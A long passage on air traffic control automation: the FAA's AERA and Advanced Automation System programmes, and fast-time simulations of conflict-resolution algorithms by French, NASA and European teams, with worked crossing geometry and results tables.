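The FAA and RAND agreed that a person who had mostly been watching would make a poor backup. The FAA therefore wanted automated backup. If the main computer failed, each controller's workstation would keep some processing power and neighbouring centres would take over other functions. RAND wanted to keep controllers involved so that they would not become mere watchers. Neither side had the facts needed to determine which approach was safer, such as how often the automation would fail and how well controllers could take over after hours of supervising it.

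Experiments could have supplied some of this evidence. At a meeting that OTA held in March 1982, James Burrows, director of the Institute for Computer Science and Technology, asked whether anyone had tested the FAA's claims about how much more work people could do with automation, or whether they were "just faith statements". Robert Simpson of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology wanted every decision to pass through a person's mind. Otherwise, he said, the machine would be controlling the traffic while the controller tried to keep up.

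OTA thought the two plans would end at nearly the same level of automation, although shared control might not bring the same gains in productivity. The FAA's 1983 packages narrowed the difference further. They addressed part of RAND's complaint that AERA neglected interim systems, and they make the FAA's objection to gradual shared control harder to understand. The final goals still differed because AERA 3 would act without the controller's approval.

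### The Advanced Automation System

The centres' IBM 9020 computers used 1960s technology and lacked the capacity to run the full AERA system. The FAA planned to replace them with the Advanced Automation System (AAS), which would include new computers, software and controller workstations. AERA 1.01 would arrive as part of the AAS, and the later packages would build on it.

The FAA chose to do this in two stages, first moving the existing software to a new "host" computer, and then replacing the software and adding processors. OTA was not persuaded by this plan. The FAA estimated that the first stage would cost $250 million, whereas upgrading the older machines at ten centres would have cost $64 million and not limited the design of the final system. The estimated total cost was $1.39 billion either way, and the FAA expected to have the full system in 1992 if it used the host computer.

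Several specialists OTA consulted thought this was optimistic. Willis Ware, a computer expert at RAND, saw technical risk throughout the plan, especially in the software, and pointed out that it made no provision for serious problems. "If anything slips, the whole thing slips," Ware said. OTA also thought the schedule might be too ambitious, and noted that the plan did not explain what would happen if engineering problems or budget cuts delayed parts of it.

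This account comes from Nelson, who worked at MITRE on the economics of the AAS and later on AERA 3. The host computers were in place by 1989. In its 1985 plan, the FAA had promised the first AAS computers in late 1992, AERA 1 in 1993, and AERA 2 and AERA 3 by 2000. IBM and Hughes led teams with competing designs, and IBM's team won. By about 1990, MITRE had roughly 150 people working on AERA, including contracted programmers. Nelson already doubted that the programme would meet its dates.

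Nelson's team found that the plan would not reduce the FAA's costs to the taxpayer, contrary to the agency's claim. Nelson expected maintenance costs to rise because each controller's workstation would have three larger displays and its own processors instead of one main display and some auxiliary equipment. The FAA also planned to merge about 180 terminal control facilities, which handle traffic near airports, into roughly 23 large centres. That might reduce staff, but the remaining controllers would earn more because their pay depended on how much traffic their facility handled. The team estimated that staffing and maintenance costs combined would at best stay the same, before counting the large cost of buying the system.

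The benefits would go to airlines and other users of the airspace, so a member of Congress looking only at the FAA's budget would have seen a large expense and no saving. AERA would let aircraft fly closer to their best routes and altitudes, and as traffic grew, even a small saving on each flight would add up to a large sum. The team predicted that the benefits would comfortably exceed the costs, even with a likely overrun. But the benefits depended on AERA, which would come after the government had paid for most of the equipment.

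In 1987 the team estimated the cost of the AAS, allowing for risk, at well above the FAA's figure. Nelson recalls an *Aviation Week* article from about 1994 that put the rising cost at around $3 billion, close to the team's estimate. The $1.39 billion estimate from 1982 is not directly comparable, because it was for replacing the en route computers and may not have covered the same work. According to Nelson, Congress cancelled the AAS in 1994, ostensibly because of its cost.

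This account needs some caution because Nelson wrote it thirty years later, no longer had the exact results of the cost analysis, and openly regretted the decision. Nelson also wrongly describes the Congressional Budget Office as an earlier name for the GAO, then the General Accounting Office. The two were separate bodies, and OTA consulted both in 1982. The error doesn't affect the economic argument, but it is a reason not to rely on the memoir alone for dates and sums. Domogala's article gives no independent support because it consists largely of extracts from the memoir. OTA's two reviews are independent, but they predate the main contract, so they can only show which problems people foresaw.

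### What ended the programme

The best-supported explanation of what went wrong is a combination of rising costs, delay and poor management of risk. OTA's specialists warned of these dangers in 1982, and Nelson says they had come true by 1994. Nelson acknowledges that those involved never reached a consensus. Many of Nelson's colleagues blamed the attempt to change too much at once. Nelson thought the scope was reasonable, and blamed managers for not planning for ordinary overruns and Congress for caring more about the federal budget than about benefits to the public.

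Procurement may have contributed. MITRE's engineers had worked closely with the contractors on the previous generation of computers, but during the AAS design competition they could only evaluate the proposals. Nelson writes that many people thought the best parts of the two designs should have been combined, but MITRE was not allowed to do that work. This is the view of someone whose employer had lost influence, and it does not show that a combined design would have cost less or arrived sooner.

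Ware had singled out software as a concern in 1982, and Nelson thought the distance between MITRE's engineers and the contracted programmers held AERA 3 back. But Nelson doesn't describe a particular software failure in the AAS, so it's unclear from the memoir how much of the delay came from the code.

The evidence that controllers' opposition stopped AERA is weaker. OTA expected that getting controllers to accept AERA might be difficult, and the FAA gave this as one reason for proceeding in stages. MITRE set up teams of controllers to work on each phase. Nelson, who was among those trying to persuade controllers, believed that the AERA 3 team had some success in convincing them that supervising the automation would be better than making every tactical decision under pressure. Nothing in Nelson's account suggests that controllers caused the cancellation.

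The safety question that RAND had raised was still open. In *The Human Air Traffic Management Role*, a MITRE report on an advanced form of AERA for 2010 and beyond, Klein hypothesized what tasks a human "traffic manager" might do and proposed research to examine them. In 1998 a National Academies panel concluded that public safety still required a system that let controllers step in after a failure, or even take over manually. AERA 3 would have needed a convincing answer to the safety question before entering service, but there is no sign that the question decided the vote on the AAS.

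One part of AERA 3 had made more technical progress. William Niedringhaus of MITRE developed a program called the Maneuver Option Manager, which used linear programming to plan manoeuvres. Linear programming finds the cheapest choice that stays within a set of limits. In its general form, it looks for the x that makes

c₁x₁ + c₂x₂ + … + cₙxₙ

as small as possible, while satisfying limits of the form

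a₁x₁ + a₂x₂ + … + aₙxₙ ≥ b.

For an aircraft, the x values could describe changes to its track, and the c values could give the penalty for each change. Each limit is a flat boundary with all the permitted tracks on one side. Niedringhaus's method used a set of these boundaries in the airspace to enclose the tracks that an aircraft could safely fly.

The same calculation gives each limit a "shadow price", the amount by which the cost would fall if the limit were relaxed slightly. If moving a boundary by one mile would save 20 kilograms of fuel, its shadow price is 20 kilograms per mile. Nelson wanted to use these prices to link the control of individual aircraft with the management of traffic across many sectors. High prices would show where relaxing a restriction would save the most, and the prices could guide flights without dictating every track. The idea went no further, and Nelson had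 no prototype to test it with.

AERA 3 never controlled traffic in service, so neither its cancellation nor the favourable economic analysis shows whether its method of resolving conflicts would have worked. The analysis counted benefits that AERA had yet to deliver. When Nelson left the FAA in 2011, the only AERA function Nelson knew to be in operation was a version of the flight plan probe, a tool of the same kind as URET.

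## Fast-time simulation of conflict-resolution algorithms

AERA did not establish whether a program could resolve every conflict in a full day's traffic. Researchers in France and at NASA later tested this in fast-time simulation. Their programs received the flight plans of thousands of aircraft and controlled every aircraft, while the researchers counted the unresolved conflicts and measured the delay.

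The French researchers Granger, Durand and Alliot thought earlier projects such as AERA had avoided the hardest part of the problem. In *Optimal Resolution of En Route Conflicts* (1997), they wrote that these projects had failed to explain what happens when three or more aircraft are in the same conflict, or how to guarantee that this never happens.

### Two aircraft at a crossing

Airliners A and B are at the same level, both flying at 480 knots, or 8 nautical miles a minute. Their tracks cross at right angles. A is 40 miles from the crossing and B is 44. After t minutes, A has 40 − 8t miles to go and B has 44 − 8t, so the distance D between them is given by

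D² = (40 − 8t)² + (44 − 8t)²

D is smallest when 8t = 42, at 5.25 minutes. A is then 2 miles past the crossing and B is 2 miles short of it, so they are √(2² + 2²) ≈ 2.8 miles apart. They would first come within 5 miles of each other after about 4 minutes and 53 seconds.

For any two aircraft at equal speeds on tracks at right angles, the rule is

closest distance = path difference ÷ √2

where the path difference is how much further one aircraft is from the crossing than the other. Here it is 4 miles. To pass 5 miles apart, the aircraft need a difference of 5 × √2 = 7.07 miles, so B has to lose 3.07 miles. At 8 miles a minute, that is a delay of about 23 seconds. If a program aims for 7 miles, to leave some room for error, the difference has to be 9.90 miles and the delay is about 44 seconds. The extra 2 miles of separation almost double the delay.

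### A third aircraft

A third aircraft, C, follows A along the same track at the same level and speed, 12 miles behind A and 52 miles from the crossing. At first C has no conflict with B, because they would pass 8 ÷ √2 = 5.7 miles apart. But delaying B by 23 seconds puts it, in effect, 47.07 miles from the crossing, so it would pass only 3.5 miles from C. The more cautious delay of 44 seconds would reduce that distance to 1.5 miles.

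The table gives the smallest delays that keep all three aircraft 5 miles apart, for each crossing order with C behind A.

| Order at the crossing | Delay to A | Delay to B | Delay to C | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 0 s | 23 s | 16 s | 39 s |
| A, C, B | 0 s | 113 s | 0 s | 113 s |
| B, A, C | 83 s | 0 s | 31 s | 114 s |

Suppose a program can only delay aircraft, looks at one pair at a time, and rejects any manoeuvre that creates a new conflict. It will reject the 23-second delay because that would create a conflict with C, and will end up delaying B by 113 seconds. A program that plans for all three aircraft together can find the solution with 39 seconds of delay. Bonzano (1998) also argued in *ISAC*, a thesis about a program that reused controllers' past solutions, that the solution to a conflict between several aircraft need not be among the solutions to the conflicts between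 pairs of them.

Planning for all the aircraft together is difficult because there are so many combinations of maneuvers. If each aircraft can fly straight on or turn 10, 20 or 30 degrees to either side, it has seven options. Two aircraft then have 49 combinations and thirteen have about 97 billion, not counting the choice of when each turn starts and ends.

A program also cannot rely on improving one plan in small steps. Every gradual change from a plan in which A crosses first to one in which B crosses first passes through plans in which the two aircraft conflict, so a program that starts with the wrong order will usually keep it.

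Sequential methods avoid the large number of combinations by choosing a path for one aircraft at a time and treating that path as an obstacle for the next. If each aircraft has seven options, thirteen aircraft need at most 91 trials. But the result depends on the order of the aircraft, and the last one may have no conflict-free path. *Cluster & Disperse* (Gharibi and Clarke, 2025) describes a sequential method that takes the aircraft in a random order and starts again with another order if it fails. Global methods search for a plan for the whole group, and usually accept a good plan without proof that it is the best.

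### ARC 2000 and rules of priority

By 1989, EUROCONTROL had a scenario for its own automated system, ARC 2000 (Automatic Radar Control). According to Granger and colleagues, the program computed aircraft trajectories using four-dimensional cones (three dimensions of space, plus time) and rules of priority between aircraft.

A priority rule decides which aircraft keeps its path and which has to go round it. This makes the search much smaller, but the rule may choose the wrong aircraft to move. If aircraft A, C and B have priority in that order, B takes the whole 113-second delay. Irvine's *Comparison of pair-wise priority-based resolution schemes through fast-time simulation* reported simulations at EUROCONTROL's experimental centre in which the aircraft that had to give way sometimes could not resolve the conflict at all. Failure was less likely when the rule took into account whether each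 aircraft could find a clear path.

Granger and colleagues criticized ARC 2000 because it did not find the best solution, needed every aircraft to have a flight management computer that could follow a path in time as well as space, and allowed for no uncertainty in speed. The last two criticisms are closely connected. If every aircraft reaches each point on its route at the planned second, a program can plan with little margin, but a single aircraft without such a computer may then disrupt the plans of those around it.

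This brief criticism comes from a rival team, Granger and colleagues, who also published results of their own without speed errors. Their technical reasons why ARC 2000 would have been hard to introduce are plausible, but they don't establish why EUROCONTROL did not put it into service or what the agency reused from it.

The same experimental centre also developed the Highly Interactive Problem Solver (HIPS), which left the search to the controller. As Bonzano describes it, HIPS tested many possible headings, levels and speeds for one selected aircraft and drew those that led to a loss of separation as "no-go zones". In the example, a controller who selected B would see a zone across its route and could bend the route round it. The zones for A and C would appear together, so the controller could see at once that a small detour was not enough.

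### CATS/OPAS and the genetic algorithm

Granger and colleagues chose a global method. Their simulator, CATS/OPAS, used flight plans as the airlines had filed them, without adjusting departure times or flight levels to smooth the traffic. It used performance tables for 69 aircraft types and advanced the traffic in steps of seconds, short enough that two aircraft could not pass head-on undetected between steps.

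Every three minutes, the program predicted all trajectories for the next twelve minutes and listed the pairs in conflict. It then joined the pairs into clusters. If aircraft A conflicted with B, and B with C, all three belonged to one cluster, even if A and C did not conflict. The solver worked on each cluster separately and returned new trajectories, which the program checked against the rest of the traffic. If a new trajectory interfered with another aircraft or cluster, the program merged that aircraft or cluster with the original one and solved the larger problem, repeating this until no interference remained.

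In the example, the first cluster would contain only A and B. If the solver delayed B by 23 seconds, the check would find the conflict with C, and the solver would start again with all three.

The solver could turn an aircraft by 10, 20 or 30 degrees and later return it to its route. It could also stop a climb early, move a cruising aircraft to the next lower level, or start a descent early. It did not combine a turn with a change of level, and it did not change speeds, because speed changes take a long time to have an effect. In one example, an aircraft would have to slow down by about 30 knots immediately to reach the crossing point 23 seconds later. For aircraft taking off or entering the airspace together, the solver could add a delay at the start.

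Each aircraft's plan consisted of four numbers: the start and end times of the manoeuvre, the angle of the turn, and any delay at the start. A plan for three aircraft had twelve numbers. The team searched these plans with a genetic algorithm, which scores a population of candidate plans, selects mostly the better ones, combines parts of two plans to make new ones, and changes some values at random. Over many generations the population tends to improve. Because the initial plans vary widely, some will have A crossing first and others B, which helps the search avoid settling on one order too early. After the last generation, a simpler method made small improvements to the best plans.

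The score had two parts. In simplified form, a plan with any conflict left scored

F = 1 ÷ (2 + C)

where C measures how severe the remaining conflicts are. A plan without conflicts scored

F = ½ + 1 ÷ (2 + M)

where M is the cost of the manoeuvres, including their number, length and delay. The first formula always gives less than a half and the second always gives more. A plan with a conflict could therefore never beat a plan without one, however little delay it caused. If nobody had to move, the score was 1.

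The solver also tried to start manoeuvres late, because predictions are uncertain and an early turn may prove unnecessary or itself cause a conflict. The program didn't change a manoeuvre once it had begun, so waiting also left more options. With perfect predictions, an early turn would be more efficient, because a small angle would have more time to take effect.

In the full test, the simulator used flight plans from 21 May 1999 to run one day of traffic over France, with 7,540 flights, and handled conflicts above 10,000 feet. (The online archive dates the paper to 1997, but this version must be later.) Without control, the traffic produced 2,758 conflicts. With the solver running, the program found 8,025 clusters and solved them all. The clusters probably outnumbered the conflicts because the program looked twelve minutes ahead every three minutes, and so could count the same problem several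 times.

About 79% of the clusters had only two aircraft. Another 1,158 had three and 542 had more than three, but only 28 had eight or more, and the largest had thirteen. About one cluster in five therefore had more aircraft than pairwise methods were designed to handle, which supports the complaint about those methods.

The solver gave 2,551 manoeuvres to 1,970 aircraft, about a quarter of the flights. Almost half of the manoeuvres were 30-degree turns, and 575 were changes of level. The aircraft that manoeuvred lost 19 seconds on average. In one problem, three aircraft were at 37,000 feet and a fourth was at 35,000. One of the three conflicted with both of the others and could not descend because of the fourth, so the solver turned three of the four.

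The team simulated the same day's traffic again with every aircraft flying straight to its destination. Conflicts without control fell to 1,803, and the average delay to the aircraft that manoeuvred fell to 12 seconds. The average flight took 46 minutes instead of 51. Flying direct saved far more time than avoiding conflicts added, which is a good argument for relaxing fixed routes if a program can handle the conflicts that result.

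But both runs assumed perfect predictions. Granger and colleagues had designed a way to represent uncertainty by treating each aircraft as a point that stretches into a line between its slowest and fastest possible positions. They were still adding it to the program and promised results within six months. In their example, which used errors of 5% in ground speed and 20% in climb rate, an aircraft expected to climb 9,000 feet in five minutes could be anywhere within a 3,600-foot range of altitudes. The program would have to keep several levels clear for it, which would create more conflicts and larger clusters. The team warned that looking too far ahead could overload the solver.

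Gharibi and Clarke point out another weakness of clusters. An aircraft that conflicts with two others that are far apart from each other puts all three in the same cluster, even though the two conflicts may be largely unrelated. A shorter look-ahead separates them, but can make the clusters too small to be useful. Gharibi and Clarke's method groups the places and times at which aircraft come closest, rather than the aircraft themselves. It moves the flights that contribute most to each group to other levels, then uses a separate program to resolve the remaining conflicts on each level.

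The method does not consider the fuel cost of different levels, and it keeps each flight at one level throughout its time in the sector. If some conflicts remain, it reports the flights involved so that they can be removed from the schedule. That may be reasonable for planning, but a controller cannot remove an aircraft that is already in the air.

### Erzberger's ordered search

NASA's best-known conflict-resolution algorithm handled one pair of aircraft at a time. Erzberger's *Automated Conflict Resolution for Air Traffic Control* described it as part of a planned system called the Automated Airspace Concept. A computer on the ground would find a new trajectory and send it to the aircraft by datalink. The system would allow much denser traffic because controllers would not have to approve each trajectory.

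For each conflict, the program received the flight plans, positions, heights and speeds of the two aircraft, and the time left before they would lose separation. It also received details of later conflicts involving either aircraft, and any restrictions on manoeuvres, such as a storm or an airspace boundary.

The program first identified the type of conflict, for example a climbing aircraft and a cruising one, or two arrivals approaching the same point. Each type had its own list of manoeuvres in order of preference. Many of the rules came from controllers, but Erzberger had to add others because the program would have to handle denser traffic and plan further ahead than controllers ever had.

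The table shows the list for two cruising aircraft whose tracks cross at a wide angle, such as A and B.

| Order | Aircraft | Manoeuvres | Options |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Preferred aircraft | Up by one or two levels, or down by one to three | 5 |
| 2 | Other aircraft | The same | 5 |
| 3 | Preferred aircraft | Detours with four lengths of delay, four angles and two directions | Up to 32 |
| 4 | Other aircraft | The same | Up to 32 |
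| 5 | Preferred aircraft | Up to three steps faster or slower | 6 |
| 6 | Other aircraft | The same | 6 |

This gives at most 86 options. The program put level changes first because simulations showed they caused less delay than turns. In the example, if B is the preferred aircraft and the next level is free, B climbs 1,000 feet, crosses above A and C, and comes back down, so the third aircraft causes no difficulty. A shortage of free levels would make the search harder.

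For each option, a second program calculated a complete trajectory from the aircraft's performance and the wind, and a third compared it with the rest of the traffic. If the trajectory stayed clear for the next 12 minutes, the search stopped. If not, the program tried the next option, skipping any that would clearly fail for the same reason, such as a climb to a higher level when the aircraft had already met a conflict while climbing to a lower one. Most conflicts that did not involve two arrivals needed fewer than five trials.

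The program normally waited until 8 minutes before the predicted loss of separation to look for a solution, because earlier predictions produced too many false alarms. If it found none, it tried again every two minutes. With between one and two minutes left, it made a last attempt, in which the new trajectory had to stay clear of conflicts for only 5 minutes. If that failed too, it passed the conflict to the Tactical Separation Assisted Flight Environment (TSAFE), a separate safety program for the last few minutes before a loss of separation. The aircraft's onboard collision avoidance equipment was the backup to TSAFE.

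### Why a delay does not guarantee separation

Erzberger first calculated turns with geometry similar to that of the crossing example. The method treats one aircraft as stationary and calculates the other's motion relative to it. It then finds the course that just touches a circle around the stationary aircraft. This solution has the least delay if both aircraft fly straight and level at constant speed, turn instantly and meet no wind. In simulation, these conditions often did not hold, and many of the manoeuvres failed. Erzberger added a 2-mile buffer to the 5-mile minimum, which increased delay, and also developed a second method.

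The second method starts with a delay and finds a detour that produces it. Let R be the direct distance to the point where the aircraft will rejoin its route, and δ the extra distance it has to fly. If the aircraft turns off at an angle ψ, the length L of the first leg is

L = (R + δ/2) ÷ (1 + (R/δ)(1 − cos ψ))

The program tries angles of 15, 30, 45 and 60 degrees. It starts with the smallest angle that makes the turn at the end gentler than the turn at the beginning. This rules out any angle below ψ, where cos ψ = R ÷ (R + δ).

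Suppose B has to lose one minute, or 8 miles, and will rejoin its route 88 miles ahead, twice as far as the crossing. The smallest acceptable angle is 23.6 degrees, so the program starts with 30. B flies 37.2 miles on the new heading and 58.8 miles back to its route.

If B turns right, towards the side A is coming from, the two aircraft stay at least 18 miles apart. If B turns left, they come within 3 miles, because B moves in the direction A is flying and meets it further on. Both turns cause the same delay, which is more than twice the 23 seconds in the first calculation. Erzberger acknowledged that the method could not guarantee separation and might produce much more than necessary. The program therefore had to calculate and check every trajectory in full before accepting it.

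### Simulated days at three American centres

Erzberger tested the program on traffic in Cleveland centre's airspace, using flight plans from 21 April 2005. To create heavier traffic, the simulation copied flights nationwide and shifted their departure times. The copying was meant to double and then triple the traffic, but the number of flights at Cleveland grew to about 2.5 and 3.7 times the original. "Arrival conflicts" in the table are those between two aircraft less than 20 minutes from the same arrival point.

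| Intended traffic | Flights | Conflicts | Arrival conflicts: resolved, average delay | Other conflicts: resolved, average delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded day | 7,000 | 830 | 99%, 76 s | 100%, 22 s |
| Double | 17,800 | 3,574 | 90%, 86 s | 100%, 25 s |
| Triple | 26,000 | 5,963 | 94%, 113 s | 100%, 31 s |

Away from the arrival points, the average delay increased by only 9 seconds while the number of conflicts grew sevenfold. This suggests that Cleveland had much unused airspace, even at the highest traffic level. Only about a third of the conflicts were between two aircraft in steady cruise, so the program also handled the climbs and descents that simpler methods often left out.

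The arrivals were harder because they all had to pass through the same point. Erzberger attributed the failures to a rule that no resolution could delay an aircraft by more than five minutes. If aircraft arrive faster than they can pass through the point, some have to wait, whichever way the program turns them. This explanation is reasonable, but it means the program could not control heavy arrival traffic without another system to meter the flow.

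*Automated Conflict Resolution*, a later study by Kupfer, Farley and colleagues, addressed whether Cleveland was an unusually easy place to test the program. They ran a newer version at the Cleveland, Fort Worth and New York centres, with traffic from 19 April 2007 at one, two and three times its recorded volume. The new version looked for up to three solutions for each aircraft (a change of level, a turn and a change of speed) rather than stopping at the first, and chose the one with the least delay.

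The program resolved all 27,628 conflicts in the nine runs. Average delays for the different kinds of conflict ranged from 15 to 45 seconds at Cleveland and from 32 to 46 seconds at New York. At Fort Worth they reached 74 seconds, because almost all arrivals there passed over four points around one large airport. The layout of the airspace therefore seems to have affected how much delay the solutions caused more than whether the program could find them.

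The perfect score does not show that the new version solved the problem with arrivals. The researchers let arrivals at the large airports grow by only 50%, even when they doubled or tripled the rest of the traffic, because the program still had limited ability to sequence arrivals. They also removed from the data some conflicts with unusually large delays or savings that they judged to be simulation errors. Without a run of the old version on the same traffic, it's impossible to tell how much of the improvement came from the new search.

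As with Spencer's two scenarios, a perfect score does not rule out rare failures. If the conflicts were independent, no failures in 27,628 would still be compatible with a true failure rate of about one in 9,000. At that rate, the resolver might fail about once every nine days in Cleveland, which had 1,028 conflicts on the recorded day. Failures that frequent would be acceptable only if TSAFE and the onboard equipment were very reliable. The simulation did not include TSAFE, and the resolver never needed it.

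### Speed errors, pilots and equipment

In all nine runs, every aircraft followed its predicted path exactly. The sensitivity study by Kupfer and colleagues varied the airspace and the amount of traffic, but not the accuracy of the predictions. They allowed for some uncertainty by using Erzberger's 2-mile buffer. The crossing example shows roughly how much error such a buffer can absorb.

If A and B fly at speeds u and v from distances a and b, their closest distance is

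D = |av − bu| ÷ √(u² + v²)

Suppose A flies slightly slower than predicted and B slightly faster, so the gap between them closes. The table shows how far apart they would pass after each of the two delays calculated earlier if nobody corrected the error.

| Speed error of each aircraft | 23-second delay, aiming for 5 miles | 44-second delay, aiming for 7 miles |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5.0 miles | 7.0 miles |
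| 2% | 3.8 miles | 5.7 miles |
| 5% | 1.9 miles | 3.8 miles |

The buffer is enough for errors of 2%, but not for the 5% in the French illustration. These are unfavourable cases, since the errors could equally move the aircraft further apart. A working program would also detect the change and could issue another instruction, but it would come later, with fewer options left, and might bring B closer to C. A simulation with perfect predictions leaves out these repeated corrections, so its success rates and delays are best-case figures.

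Pilots take time to respond as well. Erzberger's program allowed about half a minute for this when it calculated a change of level, but Kupfer and colleagues assumed no delay for the pilot, the datalink or any negotiation over the new path. Half a minute matters little with eight minutes' warning, but it can be too long when only one minute is left. An aircraft that descends at 1,500 feet a minute needs 40 seconds to lose 1,000 feet, so if the pilot takes 30 seconds to begin, it will finish 10 seconds too late. Many models also assume that an aircraft changes heading or speed instantly. Gharibi and Clarke cite work showing that this assumption causes large errors in the estimated separation.

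The French and American simulations also left out sector boundaries and coordination between sectors. Granger and colleagues planned to add both. Erzberger was preparing to connect the resolver to a real-time system in which researchers could study how it worked with controllers and pilots.

The assumption about equipment may be the hardest to satisfy during a gradual introduction. Erzberger's concept relied on datalink, and controllers would need new tools to handle aircraft without it in the same airspace. If one aircraft in ten lacked the equipment and the traffic mixed at random, 19% of pairs would include at least one such aircraft. In most of those pairs the program could still move the other aircraft, but it would have 43 options instead of 86. As in Irvine's simulations, the one aircraft left to manoeuvre might have no clear path.

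## Simulations of aircraft that negotiate their own separation, and the AGENT project

The French and American programs all made their decisions on the ground, but other researchers wanted to move the decisions into the aircraft. A controller can handle only a limited number of aircraft at once, whereas each new aircraft would bring its own pilots and computer to share the work. This idea, called free flight, dates from 1995. In its complete form, called airborne self-separation, pilots take over responsibility from controllers for keeping their aircraft apart.

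### iFly and the dispute over self-separation

Blom and Klompstra (2012), in *iFly Publishable Final Activity Report*, described two schools of researchers. One believed that self-separation would be safe enough en route even with far more traffic than at the time, while the other believed that it could not be safe enough over Europe. Both agreed that it would improve safety in quiet airspace, but neither knew how much traffic would make it unsafe. This uncertainty discouraged investment, because airlines had little reason to buy equipment that they could use only where they seldom flew.

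The EU's iFly project, which the Dutch National Aerospace Laboratory coordinated from May 2007 to August 2011, tried to settle the question. The team designed a way of flying en route without controllers, assessed its safety and economics at three to six times the busy traffic levels of 2005, and refined the design. Part of the work dealt with pilots who understand the same situation differently. For example, each crew may hold its course because it expects the other to turn.

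The team concluded that self-separation could safely handle very high en route traffic, and that the economic case was positive. This contradicts the sceptical school, but the concept existed only on paper and in models. It also left out mixed traffic, in which controllers separate some aircraft while others separate themselves. Any gradual introduction would produce mixed traffic for years.

### TCAS and the third aircraft

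Airliners already carry one system that acts without the controller. The Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS) is the last resort when separation has failed. It estimates how long two aircraft have before they are closest to each other:

τ = distance apart ÷ closing speed

Above 20,000 feet, when τ falls to 48 seconds, TCAS gives a traffic advisory, which alerts the pilots to the other aircraft. At 35 seconds it gives a resolution advisory, an order to climb or descend. Pilots must follow it even if it contradicts a controller's instruction. If both aircraft have TCAS, the units coordinate so that one aircraft climbs and the other descends. Between 20,000 and 42,000 feet, TCAS aims for a vertical gap of 600 feet, which is less than the separation minimum but enough to prevent a collision.

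TCAS works well for two aircraft, but *Self-Reorganized Supporting Tools for Conflict Resolution in High-Density Airspace Volumes* (Radanovic, Piera Eroles and colleagues, 2017) gives an example of how it can fail with four. One aircraft is cruising at 16,000 feet and another is descending towards it from 18,000. Nearby, a third is cruising at 15,300 feet and a fourth is climbing towards it from 13,000. TCAS resolves both encounters by sending the upper aircraft of each pair up and the lower one down. The aircraft at 16,000 feet therefore descends while the one at 15,300 climbs, and they collide.

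These two aircraft start only 700 feet apart vertically. If each moves toward the other at 1,500 feet a minute, they close that gap in 14 seconds, which leaves hardly any time for another advisory. The example is constructed, and 15,300 feet is not a normal cruising level, but it shows that TCAS shares the weakness of other pairwise methods.

### AGENT's place between the controller and TCAS

AGENT (Adaptive self-Governed aerial Ecosystem by Negotiated Traffic) tried to solve such problems before TCAS had to act. According to SESAR Joint Undertaking's *Adaptive self-Governed aerial ecosystem by negotiated traffic*, the project ran from February 2016 to January 2018 and received €598,750 in EU funding. It was part of exploratory research, the earliest stage of the SESAR programme. The Autonomous University of Barcelona led it, with Cranfield University, the Technical University of Braunschweig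 and the company Aslogic.

Unlike iFly, AGENT kept the controller. The aircraft would negotiate a solution while the controller watched, and the ground would impose one if they failed to agree. The table shows when this would happen, with distances for two airliners flying directly towards each other at 480 knots each.

| Time before closest approach | Distance apart | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 240 miles | Ground tools begin to look for conflicts |
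| 5 minutes | 80 miles | AGENT's negotiation can begin |
| 2 minutes | 32 miles | A short-term alarm warns the controller |
| 60 seconds | 16 miles | AGENT stops counting solutions |
| 48 seconds | 13 miles | TCAS traffic advisory |
| 35 seconds | 9 miles | TCAS resolution advisory |

Starting at five minutes is late compared with eight minutes for Erzberger's resolver and twelve for the French solver, and it leaves little time for negotiation.

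### From a pair of aircraft to a negotiation

AGENT began by looking for a conflict between two aircraft. It used their positions and speeds, along with flight plans and weather, to predict where they were going and calculate the probability of a conflict.

The program then drew a box around the airspace that the pair would cross in the last five minutes, adding 10 nautical miles on each side and 2,000 feet above and below. The aircraft inside the box formed a cluster. Many of them might be unrelated to the conflict, so the program tested four manoeuvres: a left or right turn of up to 15 degrees, and a climb or descent of up to 500 feet a minute. An aircraft joined the negotiating group, which the team called an ecosystem, if one of these manoeuvres would cause a loss of separation with it. Groups of two were "simple", groups of three or four "nominal" and larger ones "complex".

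Next, the program calculated how long the group of aircraft had to agree on a solution. It counted the combinations of manoeuvres that would keep all the aircraft apart, and repeated the count for later and later starting times. The deadline was the point at which no combination was left, which Radanovic and colleagues called the ecosystem deadlock event.

Each aircraft had a software agent that represented its airline's stated preferences, whereas some later research used trained agents. According to *Sharing the task for maximum efficiency*, an article on the EU's research results website, CORDIS, the onboard computers sent one another their preferences and the solutions they ruled out. The controller on the ground received the possible combinations, gave the pilots a time limit, and could impose a solution.

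To finish in time, the agents looked for a solution that was good enough for every flight, a method called satisficing. Suppose the limit on extra delay is 10 seconds for a flight that is late and 30 seconds for one that is early. A solution that delays them by 5 and 20 seconds is acceptable, even if a longer search might find one with less total delay.

This gives an airline a reason not to cooperate. If its agent rejects every option except flying straight on, the other aircraft may have to do all the manoeuvring. If every agent does the same, they cannot agree, and the controller has to impose a solution with less time left. The first trials used only cooperative agents. Miquel Àngel Piera, the project's coordinator, told CORDIS that experiments with uncooperative agents were still going on.

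### Four aircraft near 26,000 feet

Radanovic and colleagues worked out two scenarios in detail. In the smaller one, aircraft 1 is flying east and aircraft 2 is flying west, almost head-on. They would pass about 1.6 miles apart horizontally and 300 feet apart vertically. South of them, aircraft 3 is flying east, and north of them, aircraft 4 is flying west. The box around the first pair is about 69 miles long, 22 miles wide and 4,700 feet deep, and contains all four aircraft.

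The table shows which other aircraft each manoeuvre would bring into conflict if it began early in the five minutes.

| Aircraft | Height in feet | Turn left | Turn right | Climb | Descend |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 26,000, descending slowly | 4 | 3, soon also 2 | None | 2 |
| 2 | 25,300, climbing slowly | 3 | None at first, then 1 | 1 | None |
| 3 | 26,800, descending slowly | 1 and 2 | None | None | None |
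| 4 | 26,200, climbing slowly | 1 | None | None | None |

Aircraft 1 can climb, and aircraft 2 can descend. Either manoeuvre would separate the original pair, so the negotiation is mainly about which airline should pay for it. Aircraft 2 could also turn right, but after the first 37 seconds the turn would bring it into conflict with aircraft 1.

The larger scenario has six aircraft. At the start, three of them cannot turn, climb or descend without conflicting with another aircraft. Radanovic and colleagues found that this group would have to agree within about 100 seconds, because the number of workable combinations fell so fast. The group of four had more time because its members had more freedom to change height. The difficulty therefore depends on the directions still open to the aircraft as well as on their number.

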